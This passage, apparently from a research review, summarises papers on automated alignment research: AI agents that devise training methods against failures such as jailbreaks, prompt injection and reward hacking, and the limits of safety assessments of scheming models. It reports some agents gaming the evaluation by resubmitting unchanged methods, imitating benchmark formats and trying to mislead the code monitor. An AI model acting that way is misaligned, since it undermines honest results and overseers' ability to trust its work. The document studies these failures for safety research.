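| Jailbreaks | obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | says under pressure what it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source does not support |
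| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it does not know |

The procedure went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed earlier research on the failure.
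2. Five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared the results on a forum and a leaderboard.

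Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

Moving from 60% to 80%, for example, scores 0.5 because it closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on two tests and ignoring the third. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

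For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas, which the researchers then implemented. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea.

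Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical error of 2 points, the highest measurement would overstate its method's performance by about 5 points. The difference in cost is more informative. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding graphics processors. The people earned $150 an hour, so eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200.

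In an early test on a much larger system, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt, which used about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on simulated conversations covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of test that produced the score.

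Some agents in the main study cheated. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In other flagged attempts, agents imitated the benchmarks' format or tried to mislead the monitor. The researchers reported none of the flagged methods, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

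The blog version's title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is bolder than the paper's but less accurate, because the method needs a failure that people already know how to measure. An agent has nothing to optimise for if the failure is rare or first appears in a more capable model. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

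The result is encouraging for a strategy of dividing the problem. Once someone has stated a part precisely and built several independent tests for it, finding a partial solution may take days and cost about as much as one person's idea. Choosing the parts, building the tests and deciding what the results mean would then be the slow and expensive work.

### Errors in judging and combining the results

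*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents cannot yet be trusted with that remaining work. It considers a plan in which each generation of agents researches how to align the next, and the results go into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is secretly pursuing goals of its own. It argues that this assessment could be disastrously wrong even if the agents doing the research are not deliberately sabotaging it.

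The main distinction is between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether the result is correct, and fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Researchers cannot safely release a powerful AI to see what it does, so they test weaker models or artificial situations and then judge how far the results apply to the powerful AI. Making that judgement is a fuzzy task, and if people train agents to do it by approving or rejecting the agents' answers, the agents will learn to make the mistakes that people approve of.

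Agents may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being examined that it is in a test. Human research contains errors too, but in most sciences later experiments correct them. Physicists, for example, gave up the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, after experiments and a better theory. An overconfident safety assessment, however, could lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

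A second kind of error can arise even if every study is sound, because studies can share a false assumption, just as safeguards can share a weakness. Suppose the chance that a model is scheming starts at 50%, and each of ten studies halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on a false theory and provide no evidence, it falls only to about 5%. Agents that share weights and training data will probably share more assumptions than human researchers do, and will produce far more studies to combine. Relying on a few key studies would simplify the calculation, but somebody would have to trust the agent that selected them.

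Dividing the work further helps only as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how far this is true of alignment research. For example, one piece of a safety assessment might be how relevant a certain experiment is to a new model. This is a smaller question than whether the model is safe, but experts may still disagree about the answer. Existing methods, including most forms of debate, also assume that combining the answers is straightforward, but it is not when the answers are probabilities that depend on one another.

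The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks can be used to tell whether a method works, without open-ended human judgement. Together, the papers suggest that developers can hand out crisp parts now but should be much more careful about handing out the choice of parts or the final assessment. Many easily produced partial solutions could even make the final assessment harder, because people would have more related results to weigh.

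In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research*, Carlsmith (2025) proposes using automated researchers to improve methods for evaluating research, including ways to detect scheming. Bowkis and colleagues suggest some initial experiments. Agents could try to continue research projects whose results appeared after the agents' training data ends, or non-experts could use a new method to judge work that experts can already check. Agents could also forecast groups of related events, which would test whether they can combine evidence that is not independent. These forecasts can be checked once the outcomes are known, so researchers could train and test part of this fuzzy skill as a crisp task. They would still have to judge whether an agent that combines evidence well in forecasting would also do so in a safety assessment.
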